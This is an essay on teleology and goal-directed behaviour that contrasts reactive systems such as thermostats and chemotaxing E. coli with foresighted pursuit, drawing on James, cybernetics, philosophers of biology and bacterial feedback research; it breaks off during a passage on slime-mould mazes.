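# Teleology and Goal-Directed Behaviour: Why Reacting Is Easier than Pursuing a Future Goal

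## What is the difference between reacting and pursuing a goal?

Teleology is the explanation of a thing, or of a piece of behaviour, by the end it serves. According to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), the philosopher Christian Wolff coined the word in 1728 for the part of natural philosophy that explains the purposes of things. We often explain things this way in everyday speech, as when we say that a woman runs because she wants to catch her train, or that a heart beats to move the blood. Nobody seriously explains a rolling stone this way, but it is much less obvious what to say about thermostats, amoebae, hunting cats, and people who drive to work without thinking about the route. Some systems only respond to what is present, while others do something now because of what it will bring about later.

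In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist William James compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. The filings fly straight to the magnet and stick to it, but if a card covers its poles, they stay pressed against the card and never move around its edge. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if a wall separates them, he climbs it or finds another route. Romeo can keep changing his path to reach a fixed end, whereas the filings follow a fixed path and reach the magnet only if nothing blocks them.

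James's second pair of examples is more instructive. Air bubbles rise through a pail of water to the surface. If you invert a jar full of water over them, they get stuck under its upturned bottom, although moving a short way down and past the rim would free them. A frog in the same position also swims straight up and hits the glass, but it then searches until it has gone down, around the rim and up to the air.

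James drew his criterion of mind from such cases. It was the pursuit of future ends and the choice of means to them. He thought that an intelligent agent's idea of a future end helps determine what the agent does. He knew the criterion was awkward to apply. A headless frog with acid on its right knee wipes it off with its right foot, and if that foot is amputated, the frog will often use the left one instead. Frogs without their cerebral hemispheres often still found their way out from under the glass. Some physiologists inferred that the spinal cord and lower brain had intelligence. James reported this inference but declined to say whether it was sound.

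His hesitation was reasonable, because reaching a fixed end by varying means is weaker evidence of a goal than it looks. The trapped frog would eventually get out without any idea of the rim if lack of air kept it moving and it tried one direction after another. A similar problem arises in a maze experiment by D. A. Macfarlane, which Cziko describes in *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior*. Macfarlane's rats learned to swim through a maze to food. When he added a raised floor so that they had to wade, they did as well as before after a single run. They had clearly not learned a fixed series of strokes. Cziko concludes that they had learned where the food was and how to get there. That may be right, but a rat that had only learned to head left at a certain corner could do so whether swimming or wading.

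### The classification of 1943

Half a century after James, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to classify behaviour without referring to ideas. Their work grew out of a wartime project. As Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between how things are and how they are meant to be.

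*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) considers only an object's inputs and outputs, not its inner organisation. It defines behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. This definition is too broad to be useful, so the paper divides behaviour step by step.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first divides behaviour into active and passive. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive if it does not. A thrown stone is passive because all the energy of its flight came from the throw. A soaring bird is also passive, though less obviously, because it controls energy that remains in the air around it.

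Active behaviour is either purposeful or random. It is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, which is a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, and their examples are clearer than the definition. Engineers design a roulette wheel to be purposeless. A clock serves its owner's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but it does not move towards a final condition. A gun may also serve someone's purpose, but people can fire it at random, so hitting a target is not part of how the gun itself works. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, however, has a goal built into how it works.

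The next division is based on negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and a reference state drives a correction that always opposes the gap. The standard example is a household thermostat. Someone sets it to 20 degrees, and the heating comes on when the room is colder than that and goes off when it is warm enough. In positive feedback, according to IEEE, the engineers' professional association, the returned signal amplifies the deviation.

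Some purposeful behaviour uses no feedback once it has started. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that nerve signals from its eye would probably arrive too late to change the movement, so if the frog jumps, the snake misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues are not quite consistent here, since they also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Both statements can be true only if a signal from the goal at some time, such as the sight of the frog before the strike, is enough to count as feedback.

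Continuous feedback is usually more effective, especially when the goal moves, but it can also cause overcorrection. Suppose a machine steers towards a moving light and overshoots. The error on the other side is now larger, so the machine corrects more strongly and overshoots by even more. The swings grow until it misses the light altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient is asked to lift a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills.

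Finally, behaviour with feedback may or may not be predictive. A cat chasing a mouse is predictive, because it runs to where the mouse will be. An amoeba follows the source to which it reacts, and nothing suggests that it extrapolates the path of a moving one. A bloodhound on a trail is not predictive either, because a scent carries information about place but not about how the quarry is moving.

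Predictions can be of different orders. The cat makes a first-order prediction because it needs to foresee only the path of the mouse. Hitting a moving target with a stone takes a second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Shooting with a sling or a bow takes a still higher order. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that the nervous system of a rat or a dog probably cannot manage third- or fourth-order predictions, and that this may be part of what separates people from other mammals. They offer no experimental evidence for this, so it is best read as a guess.

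"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" acknowledges that its classification of behaviour is one of many possible. Each step picks out a feature considered interesting and groups everything else together without describing it further. The aim is to give the word "teleological" a respectable use by restricting it to behaviour controlled by negative feedback. Under this definition, a system can be both teleological and deterministic, and a future goal does not have to cause its own pursuit, as an old objection to teleology claimed.

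### Goal-directed and forward-looking

The 1943 scheme is more useful when read as two separate distinctions than as the single branching line it presents, with prediction as the last refinement of purpose. The first distinction is whether a system tends to reach the same end from different starting points and after disturbances, whatever the mechanism, which is what "goal-directed" means in the broad sense. The second is whether the system's behaviour depends on any prediction of what its actions will lead to.

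A system can be goal-directed in the broad sense and still only react. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when an open window cools the room and off when a fire warms it, but it responds only to the current temperature and the setting on the dial. Its behaviour is reactive because present signals and stored responses fully determine it. Proactive pursuit means choosing a present action because of its predicted effect on a state that does not yet exist, as when a householder turns the heating on at four because guests are coming at six.

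Prediction can also occur without a goal. For example, Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys on levers, combined oscillations of different frequencies to forecast the rise and fall of the water at a given place.

| | No prediction | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No goal | iron filings, a clock | Kelvin's tide predictor |
| Goal-directed in the broad sense | a thermostat, an amoeba following a source | a cat running to where the mouse will be, a householder heating the house for guests |

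The line between the two columns is not perfectly sharp. The most common industrial controller, the PID controller, adds up three terms based on the present error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing. IEEE's *Feedback control* describes the last term as anticipating future error. In a way it does, since an error that is growing fast now will probably be larger in a moment. But the controller has only measured the present rate of change and has not worked out what would happen if it took one action or another. Perhaps the cat does little more than this with the speed and direction of the mouse. The 1943 method cannot rule that out, because it does not involve examining the inside of the object.

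The controller lacks a model, an internal structure that lets a system work out what an action would lead to. A driver who knows the town has a model of it, so she can tell where a left turn would bring her out without making the turn. The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik gave the idea its classic form in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), published the same year as the American paper. For Craik, a model is any physical system that works in the same way as the process it imitates, in the respects that matter at the time. It need not look like the process. The pulleys in Kelvin's tide predictor, for example, do not look like the sea. A model is useful because it is cheaper, faster or more convenient than the real thing. Shipbuilders tested the design of the *Queen Mary* on a small model in a tank, and an engineer can calculate whether a bridge will hold without building it and sending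 a train across. Craik hypothesised that the brain works in the same way. An organism with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives, pick the best and respond to situations before they arise.

A model that guides an agent's behaviour has to cover the effects of its own possible actions. Kelvin's machine did not need to do this, because the tide it modelled does not depend on what anyone decides. Platt, in *Planning and Learning*, lecture slides on machine learning, defines a model as anything an agent can use to predict how its environment will respond to its actions.

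Planning means using such a model to compare courses of action by their outcomes before acting. When the driver hears that the main road is closed, she compares two other routes in her head and takes the quicker one. Platt uses the term more broadly, for any computation that uses a model to create or improve a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. A chess player who plays an opening from memory is only reacting at the board, even if she planned the moves at home.

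### Three meanings of least effort

People often say that reacting is easy because it follows the path of least effort or least resistance. The phrase can mean at least three different things, and switching between them leads to mistakes in arguments about goals.

In physics, taking the path of least resistance means sliding down a potential. A ball in a bowl has more potential energy near the rim than at the bottom, and the forces on it push it towards lower energy. Craik meant this when he wrote that in any mechanical system, roughly speaking, "the reactions take the path of least resistance". The ball makes no effort and has no alternatives. Physicists can also describe the whole flight of a thrown object as the path with the least "action", a technical quantity that has nothing to do with exertion. This does sound like a choice among routes. *The principle of least action and diffraction*,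 a thread on a physics forum, quotes Richard Feynman teasing his students with the thought: does the particle "smell" the neighbouring paths to find out whether they have more action? Described moment by moment, the particle simply gets an acceleration at each instant.

The phrase can also mean taking whatever step improves matters from where one stands. For example, a walker in thick fog who wants to reach a summit may be able to feel only the slope under her boots. She can still follow the local gradient, the direction in which the ground rises fastest, without a map, much as a bacterium moves towards sugar. This is easy in the sense that it takes little information, but it may be physically exhausting, since she is lifting her own weight against the same potential that the ball rolls down.

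A known weakness of her method is that it may bring her to the top of a foothill, where every step leads down, although the real summit is a mile away. The foothill is a local optimum, a place that no small step improves on even though better states exist further off. James's bubbles under the jar are stuck in the physical equivalent. To get higher they would first have to go lower, and the forces on them don't allow that.

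In its third meaning, the phrase refers to the action that takes the agent the least effort. The Harvard linguist George Kingsley Zipf made this into a general law of human behaviour in 1949. *Data from our man Zipf* (Dodds, 2020) sets out his wording, in which a person tries to minimise the total work of solving "both his immediate problems and his probable future problems", as he himself estimates them. The principle can therefore require work now, as when someone spends a Saturday putting up shelves so as not to hunt for tools all year. Following it takes foresight, which a rolling ball and a fogbound walker do without.

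Whether reacting is easier also depends on whose effort is counted and what that effort is spent on. A commuter who takes the usual road when a shorter one has just opened uses more petrol but less thought. If the effort of deciding counts as well as the effort of acting, reacting can take less effort overall, even when the drive is longer.

The claim that reacting is easier than pursuing a future goal can't be judged until "easier" is defined. It might mean that reacting needs less machinery, information or computation, or that it appears sooner in evolution and learning, and one of these can be true without the others. A further question is whether goal-seeking needs a special kind of explanation, or whether it is only a sufficiently elaborate arrangement of reactions that includes a model.

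## How can a state that does not yet exist explain behaviour now?

The householder turns the heating on at four so that the room will be warm for her guests at six. The warm room seems to explain her action, but it comes two hours later, and causes come before their effects. The philosopher Mihnea Capraru notes that explaining means by the goals they serve has put off many naturalists, who want every explanation to fit the natural sciences, because it seems to involve the future causing the past.

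A second puzzle is that a goal can explain behaviour even if it is never reached. Suppose the boiler breaks down soon after a householder turns on the heating. The room never warms up, and a state that never exists cannot cause anything, earlier or later. Yet the householder turned the heating on to get a warm room. Animals also pursue goals they cannot reach. A salmon swims back towards the stream where it hatched even when that stream has dried up, and a cat may crouch all afternoon at a hole with no mouse in it.

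The worry about backward causation weakens when we consider goals that are never reached. Tugby's *Teleology* gives the example of a knife that never cuts anything but is still for cutting. No future act of cutting can explain this, because none ever takes place, so the explanation must lie in what the knife is like now or in its history. Each of the four classic answers about goals likewise replaces the future state with something present or past. An answer must also explain why the behaviour is for this goal rather than another, which turns out to be harder.

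### Wanting the goal

The obvious candidate for a present cause is a thought. At four o'clock the householder wants a warm room and believes that the switch will produce one. She has this desire and belief at four, even if the boiler is about to fail. They also determine her goal, which is whatever she wants. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield defended a general theory of this kind in 1976. According to Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Woodfield's core concept of being goal-directed is wanting to achieve something, and a broader concept includes any process that comes from an inner state sufficiently like wanting.

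The American philosopher of science Ernest Nagel considered a tadpole's reliable development into a frog a genuine goal-directed process. Perhaps something in the tadpole's genetic material represents the adult frog, but Nagel could see no useful sense in which it resembles a desire or a belief. That makes it hard to explain the tadpole's growth in those terms, and kidneys and guided missiles raise the same difficulty. Okasha thinks Nagel has a strong case about the tadpole, though he allows that people may call its growth goal-directed only by analogy with themselves.

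### An evolved programme

Biologists needed an answer that also applied to animals such as tadpoles. In *Teleological and teleonomic, a new analysis*, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr (1974) observed that many of his colleagues still used the language of ends despite the misgivings of physicists and philosophers. They insisted that such statements were objective and that something important was lost without them. In 1958, Colin Pittendrigh had introduced the term "teleonomy" for the apparent purposiveness that organisms get from their evolved organisation, without a designer's foresight. The term allowed biologists to say that a swallow's migration has an end while denying that evolution itself is directed towards a goal.

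In Mayr's mature account, which Okasha sets out, an evolved programme guides a teleonomic process, which stops when it reaches its endpoint. By "programme" Mayr mainly meant instructions in DNA. A bacterium moves until it reaches a place with more oxygen, and a salmon swims until it reaches its home stream. The programme exists before the salmon starts swimming, so nothing has to act backwards in time, and the programme exists even if the stream has dried up.

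Mayr knew that animals learn, so he distinguished closed programmes, whose instructions are fixed, from open ones, which experience can modify. He thought that negative feedback, which was central to the 1943 account, only made the processes these programmes guide more precise. He put deliberate attempts to reach a goal, which he believed were common in mammals and birds, in a separate class of "purposive" behaviour.

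Nagel objected that this is too broad. When a doctor taps the tendon below the kneecap, the leg kicks. This reflex is as much a product of an evolved programme as anything in the body, but it does not seem to have a goal. According to *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (Suppes, 2012), Nagel's reason was that the reflex lacks persistence. If someone holds the shin still, the leg does not move in some other way to complete the kick.

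Nagel also objected that nobody can observe the programme. We judge that a process has a goal by observing it, so he wanted to define goal-directedness by what we can observe. Okasha rejects this argument because how we recognise a thing differs from what makes it that thing. For example, people could identify gold long before anyone knew about atoms.

Okasha's own objection is more damaging. Genes play a part in everything Mayr called teleonomic, but which genes are active often depends on triggers and conditions in the environment, so the genome is not a fixed set of instructions that starts a process and then runs it. The programme is at best a metaphor, and it gives genes priority over the environment without an argument for doing so.

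### Plasticity and persistence

Nagel preferred to look at how a system behaves and how its parts work together, an approach he called the system-property view. Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950 and R. B. Braithwaite in 1953 were among those who had developed the idea before him. The view rests on two properties, plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if it adjusts to stay on course when something disturbs it within a certain range. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) illustrates both with a falcon. The falcon shows plasticity by heading for any nearby prey from wherever it starts in a field. It shows persistence by adjusting its flight if the prey moves or something gets in the way.

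Nagel made this more exact. Suppose a system keeps returning to some state, G. He called a change in one part of the system a primary variation if it would take the system out of G when everything else stayed the same. The system is goal-directed towards G if, for some range of primary variations, its other parts change so that it stays in G or heads back to it. His example is the water in human blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. If the muscles release too much water into the blood, the kidneys remove more.

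The definition also covers disturbances from outside, such as a large drink of water. It makes goal-directedness a matter of degree, because one system may cope with a wider range of variations than another. It does not refer to wants or the future. The system's state at each moment produces what happens next, so no later state has to cause an earlier one.

### The marble in the bowl

A marble released anywhere in a round bowl ends up at the bottom, so it is plastic. If it is then flicked up the side, it rolls back and forth until it comes to rest at the bottom again, so it is also persistent. Yet hardly anyone thinks that the marble has a goal. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem, because pendulums and many other things also settle after a disturbance. Nagel admitted that without a further condition his definition would apply to nearly every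 process and so be useless.

He required the variables that govern the system to be independent, or "orthogonal", meaning that the value of one at a given moment does not fix the value of another at the same moment. The marble seems to fail this test because its position fixes the force pulling it back at that moment. If it is at an angle θ from the bottom, measured at the centre of the sphere that the bowl is part of, gravity pulls it back along the surface with a force of mg sin θ, where m is its mass and g is the strength of gravity.

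The Watt governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Two weighted arms spin with the engine. When the engine runs too fast, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, and when it slows, they drop and open the valve again. Nagel argued that if the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, because no law of nature connects them. Similarly, if a thermostat is disconnected from the boiler, the room can be at 15 degrees with the boiler either on or off.

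But a governor regulates an engine only when attached to it, and then the spread of its arms depends on the engine's speed. Similarly, in a working heating system, the room's temperature determines whether the boiler is on. If the condition requires disturbance and correction to be independent while the system is running, it excludes the thermostat as well as the marble. Bedau points out that it excludes most systems that do have goals, since they work by matching the correction to the disturbance.

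After Woodfield criticised his earlier position, Nagel set aside any dependence that the system itself brings about. The thermostat then meets the condition, because only its wiring makes the boiler depend on the temperature. Bedau answers that the marble meets it too, because only the shape of the bowl makes the force depend on the marble's position. If the bowl were smashed, nothing would pull the marble back towards where the bottom used to be. On these two readings, then, the condition either excludes both the thermostat and the marble or admits both.

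Bedau tries several other readings, but they do no better. If two independent variables merely have to affect the system, then a pendulum on a rubber band has a goal, because the air temperature changes its length. If there must be two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it qualifies. If those forces must also work in coordination, the magnetic pendulum no longer qualifies, but neither do the kidneys and the muscles, since each responds only to the water in the blood. Requiring complexity does not help either. Bedau imagines a pendulum whose length depends on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge, which is complex but has no goal.

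Bedau's broken bowl may be slightly unfair to Nagel. An engine without its governor still has a speed, and the detached arms still have a spread, so there are still two variables that can be independent of each other. When the bowl breaks, the marble still has a position, but there is no restoring force left to compare it with. A better condition may be that the system must contain a separate part that detects the disturbance and triggers the correction. A thermostat has such a part, but a marble in a bowl does not. Tugby thinks that requiring negative feedback would exclude the marble in much the same way. But then one has to examine the system's parts, which a definition based on observed behaviour was meant to make unnecessary.

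The 1943 test of whether an object supplies its own energy would also exclude the marble, since its energy comes from whoever flicks it up the side. But the test would exclude a bird soaring in search of food as well.

Bedau thinks the marble isn't pursuing a goal because its settling benefits nobody. He imagines an animal that keeps its balance using a marble-like object in a bowl-like organ. The physics is the same, but the settling now benefits the animal, so it belongs to a goal-directed system. Benefit may well be part of what people mean by goals, but it can't be required every time, because a moth that keeps returning to a candle seems to be heading for something even though it only burns its wings.

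One could also count the marble as goal-directed. Tugby asks why we should not accept that it is, but to a lower degree than a homing missile. The marble returns to the bottom only from inside the bowl, and if it lands on the floor it stays there. In the broad sense of "goal-directed", this seems right, and it does little harm as long as nobody takes the word to imply foresight. Opinions about such cases have changed before. In a passage that Suppes quotes, Nagel recalled that before Newton people thought even falling bodies and rising smoke were goal-directed.

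### The cat at the mousehole

Even if the marble example does not undermine the system-property view, the view still has to account for missing goals. Tugby discusses the philosopher Israel Scheffler's example of a cat that crouches at a mousehole from which nothing comes out. The cat does not catch a mouse by any route, so there is no plasticity to observe, and its crouching is equally consistent with waiting for a bird. With no mouse there, feedback from the target cannot show which goal the cat has.

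The natural repair, asking what the cat would have done, does not reliably identify its goal. The cat would have chased a mouse if one had come out, but it would also have gone for a bowl of cream if someone had put one down, and it was not crouching there for cream. The test can also miss the cat's actual goal. If the cat's owner would have offered it salmon just as the mouse appeared, the cat would not have caught the mouse, even though it was waiting for one.

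Woodfield considered adding, on Braithwaite's behalf, that there must be no obstacles. But nobody can list everything that might get in the way, and if an obstacle is whatever would stop the cat from catching the mouse, the test becomes empty, because it requires only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it. Tugby does not claim that every version must fail. He compares the difficulty with that of defining fragility by what would happen if someone struck the object, where attempts have met the same kinds of counterexample. He takes seriously the idea that being goal-directed is a real property of the cat, and that the cat would chase a mouse because it has this property.

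Some defenders of the system-property view added an inner representation of the goal. In a thermostat, this could be the position of the dial. Turning the dial to 20 degrees sets the heating's goal, even if the room never reaches that temperature. This solves the puzzle if the dial really represents a temperature. Tugby doubts that it does, except metaphorically, because a thermostat has nothing like a mind.

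### Doing something because it tends to work

Larry Wright, like Charles Taylor, asked why the behaviour occurs. As Koons (1998) states the analysis, a behaviour B occurs for the sake of a goal G if and only if B tends to bring about G, and B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

A dog, for example, scratches at a kitchen door because scratching tends to get the door opened. If scratching had never worked, the dog would have given up long ago. Its behaviour depends on these earlier successes, so nothing in the future has to cause it. The explanation still holds if the family is out and the door stays shut, because scratching usually gets doors opened in that house.

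The marble rolls because of the slope beneath it, not because rolling tends to bring it to the bottom of the bowl. It would roll just as readily down a slope that led off the edge of a table. A boiler, however, comes on in a cold room because doing so tends to warm the room, and an engineer wired it that way for that reason.

The drawback of Wright's analysis is that it makes goal-directedness depend so heavily on history. A thermostat whose parts had come together by accident would keep a room at 20 degrees as well as any other, but on his analysis nothing it did would be for the sake of anything. As Tugby explains, defenders of the system-property view take goal-directedness to lie in how a system works now, so they could count the accidental thermostat as goal-directed too.

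*Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior* raises a more serious objection, about behaviour directed at impossible goals. An alchemist might heat lead for years to turn it into gold. Heating lead has no tendency to produce gold, so Wright's analysis implies that he is not doing it for the sake of gold, which is plainly wrong. The paper also denies that intentional human action fits Wright's pattern at all, and the alchemist shows why one might think so. He acts because he believes that heating works, and this belief can motivate him even though it is false.

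The paper also holds that Wright has not removed the threat of reverse causation from animal behaviour. That criticism seems too harsh for the dog, which has a history of success with doors. It would be fair if an animal did something for the first time and neither it nor its ancestors had ever gained anything that way.

### The plankton

A behaviour's goal is often also its function. It hardly matters whether we call attracting a mate the goal or the function of a bird's dance. But a stag's antlers have a function and no goal, because they are not something the stag does. Wright argued in 1973 that goal and function can also differ in behaviour. Some freshwater plankton change their depth through the day. Wright wrote that the goal of this behaviour is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which experimenters can establish with artificial lights. He thought its function was to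 keep their oxygen supply constant, because oxygen normally varies with sunlight.

Okasha points out that although light is the main cue, a steady supply of oxygen is unlikely to be the benefit. The leading hypothesis, among several, is that the movement helps the plankton avoid predators. Wright's distinction still holds, since the function of a behaviour can be something that merely accompanies its goal.

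Okasha is less persuaded by Wright's further claim that the function can be a consequence of the goal. Suppose a bird pecks to get seeds, and getting seeds keeps it alive. Then getting seeds is itself useful to the bird, so one might as well call that the function of pecking.

If the leading hypothesis is right, the plankton avoid predators by reacting to light. This can benefit them because light and danger usually go together in the water where they live, though a lamp in the wrong place would presumably lead them to the fish. They need no information about what would happen if they stayed where they were.

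### With and without foresight

Okasha thinks that Mayr, rather than Nagel, looked in the right place for an account of goal-directedness. Behaviour alone doesn't determine which goal a system has, and in his view no version of Nagel's account meets all three requirements of excluding the marble, picking out a single goal and allowing for goals that do not exist. The account also fits people badly, because they often change their minds halfway or give up after one failure, even though they clearly had a goal.

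Okasha would replace Mayr's programme with an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the goal and helps produce the behaviour. A system might compare this goal with current conditions and then act to change those conditions. It is unclear whether this could explain the tadpole, because its genes would have to represent a frog.

If no such common mechanism turns up, Okasha thinks we should conclude that goal-directed processes do not form a natural kind, a class whose members share something important besides our habit of grouping them. Knowing how a salamander regrows a leg does not explain how a salmon gets home. Biologists seldom use the term. Okasha searched for papers with "goal-directed" or "goal-directedness" in the title, abstract or keywords, and only 198 of the 14,105 results came from biology journals.

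However, a system can have an inner representation of its goal and still only react. A thermostat represents its goal, if its dial counts as a representation, but it predicts nothing. Of the classic answers, only Woodfield's core idea, applied to someone who wants a thing and acts on a belief about how to get it, is limited to proactive pursuit. His extension to states that resemble wanting could cover reactive systems, and the accounts of Mayr, Nagel and Wright certainly do. Okasha points out that Mayr and Nagel would both count an insect's instinctive flight towards light as goal-directed, while researchers on animal minds use it as an example of behaviour that is not goal-directed.

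In Wright's analysis, a goal-directed action happens because it tends to bring about a result. That tendency can explain the action in two ways, which helps to distinguish reacting from pursuing a future goal. It can explain the action through the past, as when earlier scratches opened the door or when ancestors that changed depth with the light left more offspring. The animal then only needs to respond to a present signal. The tendency can also explain the action because someone works out beforehand what it would lead to, as the householder does at four o'clock. She can do this for an occasion that has never come up before, but like the alchemist she may be wrong.

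## How much can a system do by following local signals?

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food without predicting the results of its movements. It swims towards certain amino acids and sugars, called attractants. Biologists call this movement along a chemical gradient chemotaxis, and they understand it better than almost any other behaviour.

### Runs and tumbles

A swimming cell alternates between runs, in which it swims roughly straight for about a second, and tumbles, in which it turns on the spot and ends up facing a new, largely random direction. It cannot steer towards anything and can only change how soon it next tumbles.

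*E. coli* compares the concentration of a chemical now with the concentration a few seconds ago. If the concentration is rising, the cell tends to put off its next tumble, and if not, it tumbles sooner. *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (Endres, 2026) explains that the cell can't sense a direction because it is too small to measure a reliable difference in concentration between its two ends before the random jostling of the water turns it round.

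Suppose the attractant lies to the right, and runs to the right last 1.1 seconds on average while runs to the left last 0.9 seconds. The cell swims 20 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) a second. After a hundred runs each way, it is 400 micrometres further to the right than where it started, although it set off to the left just as often.

In Nagel's terms, the cell's behaviour is both plastic and persistent. The cell reaches richer water from many starting points, and if a current sweeps it back, it heads there again. Yet nothing inside it represents the richer water or the way there.

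### Why the tumble rate returns to normal

If the concentration rises and then stays high, the cell tumbles less at first, then returns to its old rate, typically in about ten seconds. This return is useful because a cell that kept making long runs in every direction would soon swim out of the rich patch it had found. It would also be less able to respond if the concentration rose again, because its tumbling rate would already be low.

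The cell's receptors control an enzyme that, when active, sends the motors a signal to tumble. Attractant on the receptors makes the enzyme less active. Methyl groups, small chemical tags that the cell attaches to the receptors, make it more active. *Robustness in simple biochemical networks* (Barkai and Leibler, 1997) proposes a mechanism in which one protein adds tags at a constant rate and another removes them, but only from active receptors. When attractant arrives, fewer receptors are active, so removal slows down. Tags then build up until activity returns to its previous level.

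Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, identified this as integral feedback, a standard method in engineering. The correction depends on the error added up over time, like the second term of the PID controller. In its simplest form, with m for the number of tags, A for the activity, A₀ for the resting activity and k for a positive constant, the equation is

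dm/dt = k(A₀ − A)

It follows in three lines that no error can remain in a steady state:

1. In a steady state the number of tags has stopped changing, so dm/dt = 0.
2. Therefore k(A₀ − A) = 0.
3. Since k is not zero, A = A₀.

The concentration of attractant does not appear in these lines. More attractant changes how many tags the cell needs, but not the activity at which adding and removing tags balance. A controller that responded only to the present error would instead need some lasting error to keep correcting. The proof assumes that the system settles and that the receptors don't run out of places for tags.

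In Barkai and Leibler's own, slightly more complicated equation, tags build up at the rate V_R − V_B·A/(K + A), where V_R and V_B are the top speeds of the two proteins, K is a constant, and V_R is smaller than V_B. Setting this rate to zero gives a resting activity of K·V_R/(V_B − V_R), which again does not depend on the attractant. It does depend on the proteins, so two cells can each return to their own resting tumble rate even if those rates differ.

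In computer models, Barkai and Leibler randomly changed all the biochemical parameters by a factor of two, and over 80 per cent of the altered systems still came within 15 per cent of perfect adaptation. In *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis* (1999), Alon, Surette and colleagues then varied the amounts of the proteins in living cells. This greatly changed the cells' steady behaviour and how long they took to adapt, but not how precisely they returned to that steady behaviour. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* points out that perfect adaptation may still be very rare in living cells, and nearly perfect adaptation may be good enough.

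A thermostat's reference state is the temperature we say it aims at, whereas the reference state of the bacterium's feedback loop is a level of enzyme activity, and the cell has no target concentration. If we inferred the cell's goal from this negative feedback, we would conclude that it was trying to tumble at a certain rate.

The loop gives the cell a short memory as it climbs. The tags take several seconds to adjust to the concentration, so they reflect an earlier concentration. The enzyme's activity depends on both the tags and the attractant now on the receptors, so it reflects whether conditions have been getting better or worse. While the cell is climbing, its own swimming keeps changing the concentration it meets. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) note in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* that this can keep the system away from its resting state.

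### How little information is enough

Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, measured how much information a cell gains as it climbs an attractant gradient. They fixed cells in place, raised and lowered the attractant concentration in small steps, and recorded the enzyme's response with fluorescent proteins. They also measured how much the enzyme's activity fluctuated at a constant concentration, and tracked freely swimming cells in gradients where the attractant rose by 10 to 50 per cent per millimetre.

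Determining whether a run is going up or down the gradient takes one bit of information if both are equally likely. In shallow gradients, the cells gained only about a hundredth of a bit per second. Runs last about a second, so each one provides about a hundredth of the information needed to determine its direction, and each decision to tumble is barely better than chance.

The cells still climbed the gradient, but slowly. They swam at about 23 micrometres a second, but moved up the gradient at an average of only about 0.4 micrometres a second in the shallowest gradient and 1.7 in the steepest. Climbing one millimetre would therefore take about forty minutes in the shallowest gradient and ten in the steepest.

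Mattingly and colleagues also calculated that a cell's maximum climbing speed grows with the square root of its information rate, so halving the rate lowers the maximum by less than a third. At a hundredth of a bit per second, a cell can climb at about 6 per cent of its swimming speed. Real cells reached 66 per cent of the maximum for the information they had, although they have no map and a memory of about ten seconds.

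Bacteria are much worse at gathering information in the first place. Attractant molecules reach the cell at random, so even a perfect counter would make errors. In 1977 the physicists Howard Berg and Edward Purcell argued that bacteria come close to this limit. But Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, found that in shallow gradients the enzyme's activity captures only about 1 per cent of the information in the arriving molecules. Noise inside the cell accounts for most of the loss. The share rose to about 10 per cent in the steepest gradient they considered. They suggest several possible reasons for the loss, including the need to work over a wide range of concentrations and detect many different substances, and the resources a better sensor would require.

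Endres (2026) argues in *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* that the cell can still climb a gradient well despite this waste. After a tumble every direction is equally likely, and noise only makes some runs too long and others too short. In a shallow gradient these errors cancel out on average. The larger amoeba *Dictyostelium* probably compares concentrations across its body to choose a direction. It lacks this protection because an error in its estimate sends it the wrong way.

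The cancellation can't be the full explanation, since simulated cells that used all the available information climbed a few times faster than real ones. Perhaps a cell with a less noisy signal could respond to it more strongly. Endres replies that those simulations rest on the same theory as the claim they support, and asks for independent simulations. Neither side disputes that real cells make steady progress on very little information.

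### A maze without a map

In 2000 Nakagaki and colleagues showed that the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* can solve mazes, as *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* recounts. *Physarum* is a single cell, large enough to see, that spreads across the forest floor as a network of tubes. Finding the shortest path through a maze seems to need more than following local signals, since a route that starts well may turn out to be long. In one experiment that *Current-reinforced random walks for constructing transport networks* describes, the slime mould first filled the whole maze, and the experimenters then put food at both ends. The tubes along the longer routes gradually died out, and after 12 hours only those along the shortest path were left.

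The path comes from the flow of fluid through the tubes. If the pressure difference between two points is Δp, a tube of length L and conductivity D carries a flow of

Q = D·Δp / L

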